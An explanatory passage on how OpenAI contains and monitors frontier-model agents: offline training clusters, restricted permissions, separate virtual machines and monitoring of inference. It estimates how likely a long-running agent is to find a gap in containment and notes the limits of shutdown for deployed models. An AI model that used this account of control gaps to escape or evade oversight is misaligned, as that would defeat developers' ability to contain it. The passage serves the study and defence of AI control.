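Containment limits what an agent can do before anyone notices. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes moving frontier model training offline. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI restricts each agent's permissions, runs the agent's work on a separate virtual machine, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models search for gaps.

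The cost of a barrier doesn't rise much when the agents behind it think for longer, so growth in inference is less of a problem for containment than for monitoring. But longer runs give agents more chances to find a gap. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of finding one in each hour it works, the chance is about 1% over 1,000 agent-hours and 63% over 100,000. Containment therefore can't replace monitoring, and OpenAI uses both, monitoring all frontier-model inference in its research environment.

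These safeguards suit distillation-led progress best, because the long runs take place in the developer's own data centres. They weaken once employees start using the model for ordinary work, when it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for alignment testing and close monitoring of the model at that stage.

In the deployment-led case, the longest runs may belong to customers, who often want agents that can browse the web and act on their behalf. Control Room doesn't cover those runs, though OpenAI has separate tools for withdrawing a public model. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and their developer may not control all of them. For models it has released, OpenAI relies more on alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous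 requests, and on investigations that can combine evidence from many accounts but take place after the agents have acted.
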